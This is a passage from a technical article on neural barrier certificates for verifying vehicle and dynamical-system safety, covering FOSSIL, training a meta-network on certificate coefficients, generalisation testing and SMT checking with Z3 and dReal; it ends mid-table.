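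The loop often needs few rounds. Peruffo and colleagues certified eight test systems in at most eight rounds each. One of them models an aeroplane steering around an obstacle, with two position variables and a heading, much like the car. For this system, the loop started with 500 samples and trained for 20 seconds. An earlier method, which trained on a fixed uniform grid and called the solver only at the end, needed about 2.1 million samples and 53 minutes of training. The solver becomes the bottleneck as systems grow. It took 0.2 seconds in total for a system with four variables and 75 seconds for one with eight.

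### FOSSIL and the choice of template

The first version of FOSSIL, released in 2021, produced Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates for continuous-time systems. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) extended it to discrete-time systems and to further properties, such as reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe set. The new version can also train a controller together with the certificate that proves it works, although the car needs only the barrier certificates.

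A user gives FOSSIL the dynamics, the sets, the number of samples, the solver and the shape of the network. The shape includes the *activation function*, the fixed nonlinear function that each neuron applies, and this choice determines the template. If the activation is squaring, each neuron computes (w₁x + w₂y + w₃θ + b)² for the car, and the output is a weighted sum of these squares. This sum expands to a quadratic polynomial with ten coefficients. Four neurons can represent every such polynomial if the output weights can be negative.

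Many different networks give the same polynomial. Swapping two neurons, or reversing the signs of one neuron's w and b, changes the list of weights but not the polynomial. Each polynomial has only one set of ten coefficients, so the coefficients are a better target for the meta-network than the weights.

Abate and colleagues use quadratic polynomials in all their case studies. The certificate is therefore simple, and most of the learning takes place in the meta-network, which has to capture how the polynomial's ten coefficients vary with the speed, turn rate, heading and initial box. A cubic would have 20 coefficients and a quartic 35, and both would be harder to check.

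A quadratic cannot follow a winding path closely, but this matters little over two seconds. When a car travels at 10 m/s and turns at 0.125 radians per second, its path strays at most 0.6 metres from the straight line between its ends, so an ellipsoid around the path need not be much wider than the path itself.

For other systems, the activation function can determine whether the search succeeds. In *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran Fossil 2.0 on seven systems with five activation functions and a one-hour limit. On a version of the aeroplane problem, Fossil took 125 seconds with the hyperbolic tangent and 1,166 seconds with softplus (a smooth ramp), and found no certificate with squaring or the hyperbolic cosine. On a system with four variables, the hyperbolic cosine was the fastest, at 7 seconds, while the hyperbolic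 tangent took 2,037 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing an activation function by using a *Kolmogorov–Arnold network*, which learns a separate one-variable function for each connection instead of applying a fixed function at each neuron. They build these functions from sines and cosines. Their tool certified all seven systems. Fossil 2.0 failed with all five activation functions on one of these systems, which has irregular initial and unsafe sets.

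That failure reflects the size of the network as much as the activation. Zhang and colleagues gave Fossil 2.0 a single hidden layer of 15 neurons, to match their own network. Peruffo and colleagues had certified nearly the same problem in about a minute, using a network with ten layers and hyperbolic tangent activations. They had also found a quadratic certificate for their version of the aeroplane problem.

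Sines and cosines would have one clear advantage over polynomials for the car, because they treat θ and θ + 2π as the same heading. But the certificate would then contain more complicated formulas for the solver to check.

### The data recipe

Abate and colleagues build their training set from problems with speeds from 1.5 to 10, turn rates from 0 to 0.125 and headings from 0 to 6.5 radians, slightly more than a full turn. They do not vary the car's position, because moving the whole problem sideways or forwards does not change the dynamics, so every initial box can be centred at the origin. They also omit negative turn rates, since a right turn is the mirror image of a left turn. If B(x, y, θ) certifies a turn at rate ω, then B(x, −y, −θ) certifies the mirrored problem at rate −ω.

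Rotation is a third symmetry, which they do not use. Turning the road and the car together leaves the dynamics unchanged, so every problem could start with the car facing along the x-axis. The examples would then no longer have to cover every heading, but the initial box would be tilted, and the software would have to enclose it in a slightly larger axis-aligned box.

Nobody knows offline where the obstacles will be, so the training problems contain none. Instead, the software treats everything outside the enlarged octagon from the previous section as unsafe. FOSSIL then looks for a certificate B that is at most zero on the initial box and positive outside the octagon. This keeps the set {B ≤ 0} close to where the car goes. The solver considers the real obstacles only on the road, when it checks the proposed certificate.

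The recipe works as stated for the two stable linear systems. The car has no bounded invariant set, so the conditions must be restricted to the working region. In Potomkin's version, the octagon cuts off the corners of a box-shaped region. Only those corners are unsafe, so {B ≤ 0} can extend out through the sides.

If FOSSIL finds no certificate after a set number of rounds, the software enlarges the octagon and tries again. The first linear system, dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −2y, is an example where this is necessary. Both x and y start between 0.5 and 1, so the tightest octagon has sides at x = 1 and y = 1, which meet at the corner (1, 1) of the initial box. An ellipse has no corners, so it cannot contain that point without crossing at least one of the two sides. Without enlargement, the search for a quadratic certificate would fail however long it ran.

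Each enlargement makes the search easier but the example less informative. Once the octagon covers the whole working region, the region contains no unsafe states, and even the constant function B = −1 passes. At a maximum size, the software stops searching and labels the problem unsafe, although a failed search does not prove that it is unsafe.

The software moves the initial box through the state space in small steps and starts each search from the most recent certificate it found. This saves time, because a certificate for one box is often nearly valid for the next. It also keeps the coefficients of neighbouring examples similar. They could otherwise differ widely, because most problems have many certificates.

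A system with one variable shows what can go wrong if the certificates are not similar. Let dx/dt = cos(2πx), with an initial set around x = 0 and an unsafe set x ≥ 2. The functions x − 0.5 and x − 1.5 are both valid certificates, because the state moves left at x = 0.5 and at x = 1.5. Nothing in the training data favors either one, so a network trained on both may output their average, x − 1. But at x = 1 the state moves right, so the solver would reject this candidate even though both training examples were correct.

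Finally, Abate and colleagues create extra examples by multiplying the coefficients a of a certificate B by random noise, ã = a·c, where c is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1. They check each new certificate before adding it to the training set. As printed, the formula uses a single number c for all the coefficients. If c is positive, the new certificate cB has the same sign as B at every state, so it passes the check and the training set then contains two answers to the same problem that differ only in scale.

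The noise produces new sets only if the software draws a separate value for each coefficient. The check is then essential, because small changes can break the first condition. For example, the tilted ellipse 0.2x² + 0.1xy + y² − 1.3 is zero at the corner (1, 1) of the initial box, so half of all small independent changes to its coefficients make it positive there. Multiplying also leaves a zero coefficient at zero, so this noise cannot tilt the upright ellipse 0.2x² + y² − 1.2. Differences in scale are easy to remove by dividing every list of coefficients by its largest absolute value before training.

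### Faster generators

Abate and colleagues write that any tool that produces certified barrier functions could supply the examples in place of FOSSIL, and that the offline stage depends heavily on how precise the tool is and how well it scales. Potomkin names FOSSIL's limits as the main restriction on the whole method.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate solver from the loop. The method computes its loss over whole sets of states instead of samples. It passes the initial set through the network to compute an upper bound on B there. The first term of the loss is that bound if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the unsafe set, the method computes a lower bound on B, which must exceed a small margin. For the third condition, it splits the state space into pieces,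 discards those in which B provably has no zero, and computes an upper bound on the Lie derivative in each of the others. A total loss of zero proves that all three conditions hold at every state.

The disc B = x² + y² − 2 for the first linear system is a simple example. On the initial box, x² and y² both lie between 0.25 and 1, so B lies between −1.5 and 0 and the first term of the loss is zero. On the piece where x and y are both between 0 and 0.5, B is at most −1.5, so the software discards that piece. On the piece where x is between 1 and 1.2 and y is between 0.8 and 1, B could be zero, but the Lie derivative −2x² − 4y² is at most −4.56, so this piece adds nothing to the loss either.

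The actual software uses *zonotopes*, symmetric polytopes that fit the sets more tightly than boxes. The bounds are still conservative, so a valid certificate can have a positive loss if the pieces are too large. On a system with an exponential and a sine in its dynamics, every training run with the two coarser settings failed, regardless of network size. With a finer setting and the deepest network, nine of ten runs succeeded. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Small margins protect two of the conditions against rounding, but the condition on the initial set has no margin.

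Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared their method with three tools on 13 benchmarks, using ten random starting points for each. Besides FOSSIL, they tested SynNBC, which trains a neural network in a counterexample loop but checks it with sum-of-squares programming, and PRoTECT, which searches for polynomial certificates by sum-of-squares optimisation. The table gives mean times in seconds for ten of the benchmarks, with the success rate where only some runs succeeded. A dash means the tool produced no certificate.

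| Benchmark | Variables | Set-based | FOSSIL | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 |
| Two Barriers | 2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | – | – |
| Peruffo, linear | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| Peruffo, linear | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Peruffo, linear | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 25.6 | 67.8 |
| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 | 5.7 (90%) | – | – |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
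| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

Set-based training succeeded in every run and was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the 13 benchmarks, even though FOSSIL ran on a more powerful processor. It saved the most time on the linear system with eight variables, taking 1.0 second compared with FOSSIL's 47.7. FOSSIL was faster on the other four, and was about 190 times as fast on one of them, Exponential.

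The benchmark with eight variables is also easier than its size suggests. Its set-based network had a single linear layer, so the certificate was a plane that divides the state space in two. Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose the network size, the learning rate and the fineness of the pieces separately for each benchmark. Their perfect success rate depends on this tuning. On the Lyapunov benchmark, the rate ranged from 0 to 100% across the settings they tried. Thousands of car problems that differ only in speed, turn rate, heading and box could probably share the same settings, but the car is not among the 13 benchmarks.

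Sum-of-squares methods need no training, but they require polynomial dynamics, and rounding errors can make their results invalid.

Peruffo and colleagues measured the second drawback on their eight systems. A sum-of-squares program quickly produced candidates for five of them, but the solver confirmed only one, refuted another, and ran out of time on the other three, whose coefficients varied widely in size and had many decimal places.

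The dynamics must be polynomial, but the car's equations contain cos θ and sin θ. Replacing θ with the state variables C = cos θ and S = sin θ solves this by giving dx/dt = vC, dy/dt = vS, dC/dt = −ωS and dS/dt = ωC, which is a linear system for fixed v and ω. A quadratic template then has 15 coefficients instead of ten.

A language model can also take the learner's place. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a candidate certificate as a formula, and the software tests it on sample states before sending each condition to an SMT solver. If the solver cannot settle a condition, a second agent tries to prove it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the model, which may propose up to five candidates. The system certified 81 of 105 stability and safety problems, 63 of them with the first proposal.

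Fossil 2.0 certified 8 of the 49 problems it could accept, within 40 minutes each, and only 5 of those certificates were still valid when Cao and colleagues enforced the exact conditions. LLM2Cert certified 38. In the set-based study, FOSSIL's success rate was at least 70% on every benchmark, so it depends heavily on the choice of problems.

LLM2Cert looks less suitable for a training set of thousands of small, similar problems. Its full run took 2.5 hours for 105 problems, or about 86 seconds each, and nothing keeps the coefficients of successive proposals close together. However, it can prove a formula for all values of a parameter at once, so a single certificate written in terms of v and ω, if the model can find one, could replace many separate examples.

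### Signs of a poor training set

A training set can be poor to learn from even if every certificate in it is valid, for example when the failed searches follow a pattern. A failed search adds no example to the set, so if FOSSIL fails mostly at high speeds or with large initial boxes, the meta-network has to extrapolate in those cases. The total of 5,414 successes does not show such gaps, but mapping the failures by speed, turn rate, heading and box size would.

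Another warning sign is an octagon that the software had to enlarge many times, because {B ≤ 0} may then cover much more road than the car can reach. A network that learns from such examples will propose valid but loose certificates, which overlap real obstacles and cause false alarms. Comparing the area of {B ≤ 0} with the area covered by the simulated trajectories would show how loose each example is.

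Large jumps in the rescaled coefficients between neighbouring problems suggest that starting each solve from the previous solution has not kept the answers consistent. The network may then learn invalid averages of those answers, as in the cosine example.

Certificates with no margin are also hard to learn from, because the network's output is never exact. For the tilted ellipse and the unsafe set x ≥ 3, any constant c from 1.3 to about 1.77 gives a valid certificate. When c is 1.3, half of all small independent errors break the first condition. When c is 1.5 and the errors are around 5% in each coefficient, fewer than 2 in 100 would break it.

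The training problems should also match those the car will meet. In the simulated drive, the base controller sets the speed to 0.2·(1 − e^(−3.54d)), where d is the distance to the target. This speed never exceeds 0.2, but the training speeds start at 1.5, so every speed in that drive was outside the network's training range unless the two numbers use different units or one is a misprint.

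## Training the meta-network and testing how far it generalises

The meta-network is trained on these certificates. It takes a description of the initial set and returns the coefficients of a candidate certificate in one step, whereas FOSSIL finds certificates by searching.

A box in the plane is defined by four numbers, its centre and half-width along each axis, and a quadratic in two variables has six coefficients. For the linear systems, the network therefore takes four numbers and outputs six. The car's box has six numbers, but the x and y of its centre are always zero because the software moves every problem to the origin. The network takes the other four, plus the speed v and turn rate ω that the controller has chosen, and outputs ten coefficients. Potomkin encodes the box through its support vectors, which carry the same information.

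The layers use the *ReLU* activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise the mean absolute error on the coefficients,

L = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − N(X₀ᵢ)|,

where n is the number of examples, X₀ᵢ is the i-th initial box, aᵢ is the list of coefficients that FOSSIL found for it and N is the network. The error for one example is the sum of the errors in its coefficients.

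### Where the obstacles enter

The formula includes the initial set but not the unsafe set, although the abstract describes certificates that depend on both. During training, the unsafe set is everything outside the octagon around the simulated trajectories. The box and the control values already determine this set, except for variation from the random samples and any enlargement, so a separate input for it would add little.

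At run time, only the SMT solver takes the real obstacles into account. The network that Abate and colleagues trained maps just the box and controls to coefficients, so it returns the same certificate for an empty road as for a crowded one. In the straight-driving example, with barriers 2.5 metres to either side, the solver rejects y² − 1.3 − 0.3x but accepts y² − (1.06 + 0.06x)². A network that has learned to return the first function will cause the same false alarm every time the car meets those barriers. To avoid this, it must learn to return a tight certificate whatever obstacles are present.

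A network can take the unsafe set as an input. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, Ren and Zhao (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 100,000 problems, each written as text that lists the dynamics, the initial box and the unsafe box. The model outputs a polynomial, and sum-of-squares optimisation checks it.

### Why similar boxes should have similar certificates

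Learning from examples works only if similar inputs have similar answers. Abate and colleagues assume this, arguing that trajectories depend continuously on their starting points, so similar initial sets have similar certificates.

This is plausible because one certificate often covers many neighbouring boxes. An example is the damped spring with the tilted ellipse 0.2x² + 0.1xy + y² − 1.5 and an initial box where x and y lie between 0.5 and 1. At a corner (s, s) the function equals 1.3s² − 1.5, which stays at or below zero until s reaches about 1.07. The upper corner of the box can therefore move out by 7% without changing the coefficients. If the constant were 1.3 instead of 1.5, the corner could not move out at all.

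Even when a nearby certificate exists, FOSSIL may not find it, because it starts from random weights and stops at the first valid function. Starting each search from the last solution reduces the variation, but only between boxes searched consecutively. If the software sweeps a grid row by row with 17 boxes in each row, a box's neighbour in the next row comes 17 searches later, and the coefficients may have drifted by then. Even consecutive certificates can differ considerably if FOSSIL succeeds on one box at the first attempt and needs an enlarged octagon for the next.

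Kotary, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Learning Hard Optimization Problems*, measured the effect of such jumps on networks that predict solutions to scheduling problems. Their problems differed only in how long one machine took to do its tasks, but a standard solver, run separately on each, returned schedules that changed abruptly from one problem to the next. A network trained on these schedules reached a low test loss, but its predictions were inaccurate and broke the constraints. Training on equally good schedules that changed smoothly reduced both the errors and the constraint violations. They also show that the more a function's slope varies, the less accurately a ReLU network of fixed size approximates it.

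### Averages of valid certificates

When similar boxes have several different answers in the training set, the network tends to learn an output somewhere between them. If B₁ and B₂ are both valid for the same problem, their average B always meets the first two conditions, because B₁ and B₂ are both at most zero on the initial set and both positive on the unsafe set.

The third may not, because it restricts each function's Lie derivative only where that function is zero. Where the average is zero, B₁ and B₂ are usually nonzero with opposite signs, so their Lie derivatives there can have any sign. The earlier cosine example failed for this reason.

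A linear system dx/dt = Ax is an important exception when the certificates have the form xᵀPx − c, with P a symmetric matrix and c positive. The Lie derivative of such a certificate is xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, which is linear in P, so the Lie derivative of an average is the average of the Lie derivatives. If two certificates both have Lie derivatives that are negative everywhere except at the origin, so does their average. The origin is not on the boundary because c is positive, so the average still meets all three conditions. This argument covers ellipses centred on the origin, such as those in the hand-worked examples. The full quadratic template also allows ellipses centred elsewhere, for which the Lie derivative has extra terms and the average can fail.

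The car has no such protection, but a stricter condition on the training examples would provide it. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Kong, He and colleagues, 2013) requires the Lie derivative to be at most λB at every state, for a fixed number λ. Along a trajectory from a starting state x₀, B is then at most B(x₀)e^(λt), so it never becomes positive. If two functions satisfy this inequality with the same λ, so does their average, because the two inequalities can be averaged. Setting λ = 0 gives the older rule that B may never rise, for which *Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2023) gives the same proof. A negative λ lets B rise towards zero without crossing it, which allows tighter certificates.

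The absolute-error loss causes a further difficulty. Squared error pulls a prediction towards the mean of conflicting targets, whereas absolute error pulls each coefficient separately towards its median. Consider three certificates for the first linear system (dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −2y), with the same initial box as before and the unsafe set x ≥ 2.5:

- x² + 3y² − 4
- 3x² + y² − 4
- 3x² + 3y² − 6

All three are valid. Their median coefficients are 3, 3 and −4, which give 3x² + 3y² − 4. This equals 2 at the corner (1, 1) of the initial box, so even the first condition fails. If we first divide each list by its largest coefficient, the medians give 0.5x² + 0.5y² − 1, which is valid. Rescaling therefore matters more with this loss than with squared error.

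### Small errors in the coefficients

Even when every problem has a single target, a low loss does not guarantee a valid certificate. An error in a coefficient changes B by that error times the term the coefficient multiplies, and those terms are large at the end of a two-second drive.

Written out, the certificate y² − (1.06 + 0.06x)² is

y² − 1.1236 − 0.1272x − 0.0036x².

At the corner of the barrier, where x = 21 and y = 2.5, B equals about 0.87. If the network returns −0.0056 for the last coefficient, which multiplies x², the error is only 0.002. But x² is 441 there, so B falls by 0.88 and becomes slightly negative, and the solver rejects the certificate. If the network instead returns −1.3236 for the constant, an error of 0.2, all three conditions still hold, yet the loss is 100 times larger than for the first error.

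Weighting each coefficient's error by the typical size of its term would correct part of this. The training loss could also penalise violations of the conditions at sample states, as FOSSIL's loss does, so that the network learns from the conditions as well as from FOSSIL's answers.

A large coefficient error can also be misleading, because a prediction far from the stored answer may still be a valid certificate. For this reason, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024, *Global Lyapunov functions*), who trained networks to predict Lyapunov functions, scored each prediction with a verifier instead of comparing it with the stored solution. Abate and colleagues also use a solver to score their network.

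### Using the car's symmetries

The shift and mirror symmetries greatly reduce the training data needed. Ten values each of x, y, heading, speed and turn rate would give 100,000 problems. The shift symmetry reduces these to 1,000, and the mirror symmetry halves that to 500.

On the road, the software has to undo both symmetries. If the car is at (120, 45), the network's certificate B(x, y, θ) becomes B(x − 120, y − 45, θ). For a right turn, the software mirrors the left-turn certificate by reversing the signs of four of the ten coefficients, those of y, θ, xy and xθ.

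Mirroring can move the heading outside the network's training range of 0 to 6.5 radians. For example, a heading of 0.3 becomes −0.3. Adding a full turn (2π) gives 5.98, which is inside the range, so the certificate for the real car is B(x, −y, 2π − θ).

The equations have another symmetry that Abate and colleagues do not mention. The Lie derivative for the car is

v cos θ · ∂B/∂x + v sin θ · ∂B/∂y + ω · ∂B/∂θ.

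Halving both v and ω halves this at every state and leaves its sign unchanged. The car then follows the same arc at half the speed and covers only the first part of it in two seconds. A certificate for v = 10 and ω = 0.1 is therefore also valid for v = 5 and ω = 0.05, although it is looser than necessary.

These reductions matter because the training set is fairly small. If all boxes were the same size, its 5,414 certificates would cover a grid of about 17 values each of speed, turn rate and heading, with headings roughly 22 degrees apart. If the box's three side lengths also vary, the same number of certificates covers only about four values of each of the six inputs.

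### The validity test

Abate and colleagues trained the car's network for 750,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. They then tested each network on 1,000 new initial boxes of random position and size, using dReal, an SMT solver that can handle sines and cosines, to search for violations. The table gives exact 95% binomial intervals for the failure rate.

| System | Valid | Failures in 1,000 | 95% interval for failure rate |
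|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, real eigenvalues | 99.3% | 7 | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Linear, complex eigenvalues (damped spring) | 99.2% | 8 | 0.3% to 1.6% |
| Car | 99.5% | 5 | 0.2% to 1.2% |

The intervals overlap so much that the car's slightly better score means little. At one check every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, a failure rate of 0.5% would interrupt the drive about nine times an hour, with a range of about 3 to 21 across the interval. Each failure leads to a fallback action, not a collision. Some failures may be false rejections, since dReal can return a counterexample that is not a real violation.

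The boxes were new, so the scores are good evidence that the networks did more than memorise their examples. For the linear systems, however, the test boxes came from the same domain as the training boxes and lay between them. The abstract says that the meta-network generalises to regions of the state space "outside the training set", which is easy to read as the larger claim that it generalises beyond that domain.

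The test may have gone further in box size. According to the thesis, Potomkin trained the network for the first linear system on boxes of one fixed size and tested it on boxes of many sizes. How hard that test was depends on the sizes used. A certificate for a box is also valid for any smaller box inside it, so only boxes larger than the training boxes show whether the network has learned how certificates change with size.

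A more serious limitation is that the validation used an empty unsafe set. A network that always returned the constant function B = −1 would therefore pass for 100% of the boxes, more than any of the three trained networks, even though it would be useless near an obstacle.

The trained network did not learn this constant function, since plots of the simulated drive show a boundary where B = 0, and the constant function has none. But neither the validity rate nor the two-second comparison with FOSSIL measures how tight the certificates are. In both, a valid certificate that covers most of the working region counts the same as a tight one.

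Ren and Zhao included the unsafe set in their check, and their model produced a valid certificate for 61% of 1,000 new problems. The rate fell from 81.6% with two state variables to 50% with five. The dynamics changed with every problem, which made their task much harder, so the gap between 61% and 99.5% does not show that one network learned better than the other. Their test problems came from the same generator as the training problems. The generator starts from a random polynomial B and builds dynamics that make B fall, so a high score could partly reflect having learned to reverse that construction.

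### Beyond the training range

Results will probably be worse outside the domain. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks become almost exactly linear along any straight line from the origin soon after the inputs leave the range of the training data, so they fail to fit most curved functions there, including quadratics and cosines. The proof covers very wide networks with two layers, but experiments with other depths and widths gave the same result.

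The first linear system shows how this could break a certificate. Let x and y start between s/2 and s, and use the template x² + y² − c. The corner (s, s) requires c to be at least 2s². Suppose that a network learns c = 2s² exactly for boxes up to s = 1 and then continues in a straight line with the same slope. At s = 2 it returns 6, but c must be at least 8, so B is positive at the corner of the initial box. Adding a margin to the training examples only moves the failure to larger boxes. If the examples use c = 2.5s², the straight line stays valid up to about s = 1.8.

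Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate better when their design already includes the kind of nonlinearity found in the target function. A two-layer network with a squaring activation extrapolated quadratics well, but a four-layer one did not. Smooth activations do not guarantee good extrapolation, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that the theorem for ReLU does not automatically carry over to them.

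For linear systems, rescaling avoids the need to extrapolate to box sizes outside the training range. If B(x) is a certificate for a box and an unsafe set, then B(x/s) is a certificate for both enlarged s times about the origin, because scaling a trajectory of a linear system gives another trajectory. The software could shrink a large box and its unsafe set into the training range, use the network to generate a certificate, and scale that certificate back up.

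Nonlinear systems generally lack this property, which makes one omission in the thesis important. Potomkin produced certificates for a model of a jet engine,

dx/dt = −y − 1.5x² − 0.5x³ − 0.5, dy/dt = 3x − y,

but did not train a meta-network on it, on the grounds that its behaviour is qualitatively similar to the damped spring's. Its trajectories may look similar, but the squared and cubed terms mean that a certificate for a small box cannot simply be enlarged. The car is therefore the only nonlinear system on which anyone has tested this meta-network.

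If the simulated drive's printed top speed of 0.2 really is below the training range, the speed symmetry would help with gentle turns but not with tight ones. A car with v = 0.2 and ω = 0.01 follows the same arc as one with v = 1.5 and ω = 0.075, which is inside the range. The sharpest arc in training has a radius of 12 metres, from v = 1.5 and ω = 0.125. The base controller sets the turn rate to 0.06 times the heading error, so at a speed of 0.2 any error above about 16 degrees produces a sharper arc than any in training.

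Alfarano and colleagues measured how much accuracy a certificate-predicting network can lose in this way. They trained it on a million polynomial systems, each built backwards from a randomly chosen Lyapunov function. With 50 guesses per problem, it solved practically all new systems built the same way. It solved 73% when they instead drew systems at random and kept those that a conventional solver could handle. On a related set of problems, where the network had to find a weaker kind of function, it solved 35%. Adding just 300 examples of the weaker kind to the training set raised this to 89%. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on familiar problems and still do poorly on others, though a few well-chosen training examples may recover much of the lost accuracy.

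### A better test

A test of generalisation for the car would withhold whole ranges of the inputs from training. Some of these should be gaps inside the domain and others should lie at its edges, since a network may fill a gap well and still extrapolate badly. One possible split is:

| Input | Training range | Withheld for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 to 5 and 6 to 8 | 5 to 6 and 8 to 10 |
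| Turn rate | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.125 |
| Heading | all but one 45-degree sector | that sector |
| Box sides | up to a fixed length | up to 1.5 times that length |

Withholding positions would be pointless for the car. For the linear systems, where position does matter, the test should withhold part of the plane.

The test also needs obstacles. With v and ω fixed, the car moves along a known arc, so obstacles can be placed at a chosen distance from everything the car could reach, say 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 metres. Every such problem is safe by construction, so every rejection is a false alarm. Plotting the false alarm rate against the distance would show how tight the certificates are. The constant function B = −1 would fail any of these problems with an obstacle inside the working region. The layouts should include obstacles on one side, on both sides and just beyond the end of the path, because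 an ellipsoid that avoids the obstacles in one layout may overlap those in another.

Two comparisons would help explain the failures. The first is to run FOSSIL on the same problems with a very long time limit. If it also finds no quadratic certificate, the cause may be the template rather than the network. The second is to reuse the certificate from the closest training problem unchanged. If this works nearly as well as the network, the network adds little to the examples it learned from.

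A thousand problems are too few to precisely measure a failure rate this low. If the true rate is 0.5%, estimating it to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 problems. Abate and colleagues report that producing and checking a certificate takes less than 0.7 seconds, so a test that size would take under four hours on similar hardware.

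## Checking a proposed certificate in time

Even a meta-network that does well in such a test will sometimes return coefficients that do not give a valid certificate. These errors do not make the car unsafe, because a solver checks every candidate and the working-region theorem holds for any function that passes.

The network outputs the ten coefficients of a quadratic in three variables, and the solver checks whether that quadratic is a valid certificate. This check does not involve the network's weights. Proving in advance that the network returns a valid certificate for every box, speed and turn rate would be much harder, because the formula would have to contain every weight.

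The software can also change the coefficients before the check, either by rounding them to three decimals, which may make the problem easier to solve, or by adding a small margin. If the altered function passes, it is a certificate, whether or not the network's original output would have passed.

### Three queries

Each query is the negation of one condition and asks the solver for:

- **Initial query:** a state in the initial set with B(x) > 0.
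- **Obstacle query:** an unsafe state in the working region with B(x) ≤ 0.
- **Boundary query:** a state in the working region with B(x) = 0 and a Lie derivative of zero or more.

Only the obstacle query depends on where the obstacles are. If the sensors detect a new obstacle and nothing else changes, the software needs to repeat only that query. It can also split that query into separate queries, one for each obstacle, and run them in parallel.

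The boundary query uses the car's Lie derivative from the previous section,

v cos θ · ∂B/∂x + v sin θ · ∂B/∂y + ω · ∂B/∂θ.

Since B is quadratic, its partial derivatives are linear. For example, if the terms of B that contain x are a₁x + a₄x² + a₅xy + a₇xθ, then ∂B/∂x = a₁ + 2a₄x + a₅y + a₇θ. The initial and obstacle queries contain only polynomials, while the boundary query also contains a sine and a cosine.

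### A slope that passes and one that fails

The straight-driving car with an uncertain heading shows how the queries work. Its speed, initial set and working region are the same as before, but the barriers now occupy |y| ≥ 2.8 for x between 15 and 21.

For a candidate of the form B = y² − c − sx, the Lie derivative is 20y sin θ − 10s cos θ. The table compares slopes s of 0.3 and 0.1. For both slopes, c is 0.01 larger than in the earlier example, to leave a margin on the initial set.

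| | y² − 1.31 − 0.3x | y² − 1.11 − 0.1x |
|---|---|---|
| Largest B on the initial set | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Smallest B on the barriers | 0.23 | 4.63 |
| Largest Lie derivative where B = 0 | −0.24 | 0.79 |

The function with slope 0.3 passes all three queries. The one with slope 0.1 fails the boundary query, for example at x = 11.4, y = 1.5 and θ = 0.05, where B is zero and the Lie derivative is about 0.5.

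The car can reach this state. If it starts at x = 0 and y = 0.93 with a heading of 0.05, it gets there after 1.14 seconds and crosses the curve B = 0 outwards. But it is not in danger, because it never goes beyond about |y| = 2 and the barriers start at |y| = 2.8.

A solver can use interval arithmetic to prove that the slope of 0.3 passes. It starts with the bounds of the working region, |y| ≤ 3 and |θ| ≤ 0.05. Within them, 20y sin θ is at most 2.999 and 3 cos θ is at least 2.996, so these bounds alone cannot rule out a Lie derivative slightly above zero. However, the query also requires B = 0, so y² = 1.31 + 0.3x, which is at most 7.61, and |y| is at most 2.76. With this tighter bound, the Lie derivative is at most about −0.24, and no violation is possible. When narrowing the intervals is not enough, the solver splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part.

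### Z3 and dReal

FOSSIL can use either of two SMT solvers, Z3 or dReal. Abate and colleagues use dReal for the car because it can handle general nonlinear functions, while Z3 is limited to polynomials.

Z3 has the advantage of answering polynomial queries exactly. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that Z3's answers for polynomial systems are sound and complete. Any solution it finds is a real violation, and the condition holds if it finds that no solution exists. Z3's method divides the state space into cells on which no polynomial in the query changes sign. In the worst case, the number of cells grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so the method is practical only for small problems.

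Z3 can sometimes check a car certificate too. The straight-driving functions do not contain the heading θ, so the boundary query contains only its sine and cosine. Replacing these with variables S and C, where S² + C² = 1, C > 0 and |S| ≤ 0.05, makes the query polynomial. The limit on S allows slightly more headings than the original problem, so it cannot cause Z3 to miss a violation. This substitution doesn't work for a general quadratic certificate, where θ also appears outside the sine and cosine.

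### Numerical tolerance

dReal works to a tolerance δ, which the user sets, and has two possible answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that no state satisfies the query, which is a proof. "δ-satisfiable" means that some state satisfies a weakened query, in which each inequality or equation may be off by up to δ. The state it reports may therefore not be a real violation.

The original straight-driving certificate, B = y² − 1.3 − 0.3x, can produce a spurious violation. It is valid when the barriers are at 2.8, but it equals zero at the rear corners of the initial box. Those corners do not satisfy the initial query, B > 0, but they do satisfy its weakened version, B > −δ, so dReal may report a violation there however small δ is. Changing the constant from 1.3 to 1.31 lowers B to −0.01 at those corners, which solves the problem for a tolerance of 0.001.

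A certificate with enough margin never has this problem. Suppose B is below −δ on the initial set and above δ on the obstacles, and its Lie derivative is below −δ wherever B is between −δ and δ. Then even the weakened queries have no solution, so dReal must return "unsatisfiable" if it has time to finish.

The tolerance is an absolute number, so the scale of B matters too. Dividing B by 100 gives an equally valid certificate, but a margin of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0001, which is below a tolerance of 0.001. If the training software scaled the coefficients down, the checking software should scale them back up before calling dReal.

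### Four outcomes

A check can end in four ways:

| Outcome | Result from the solver | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
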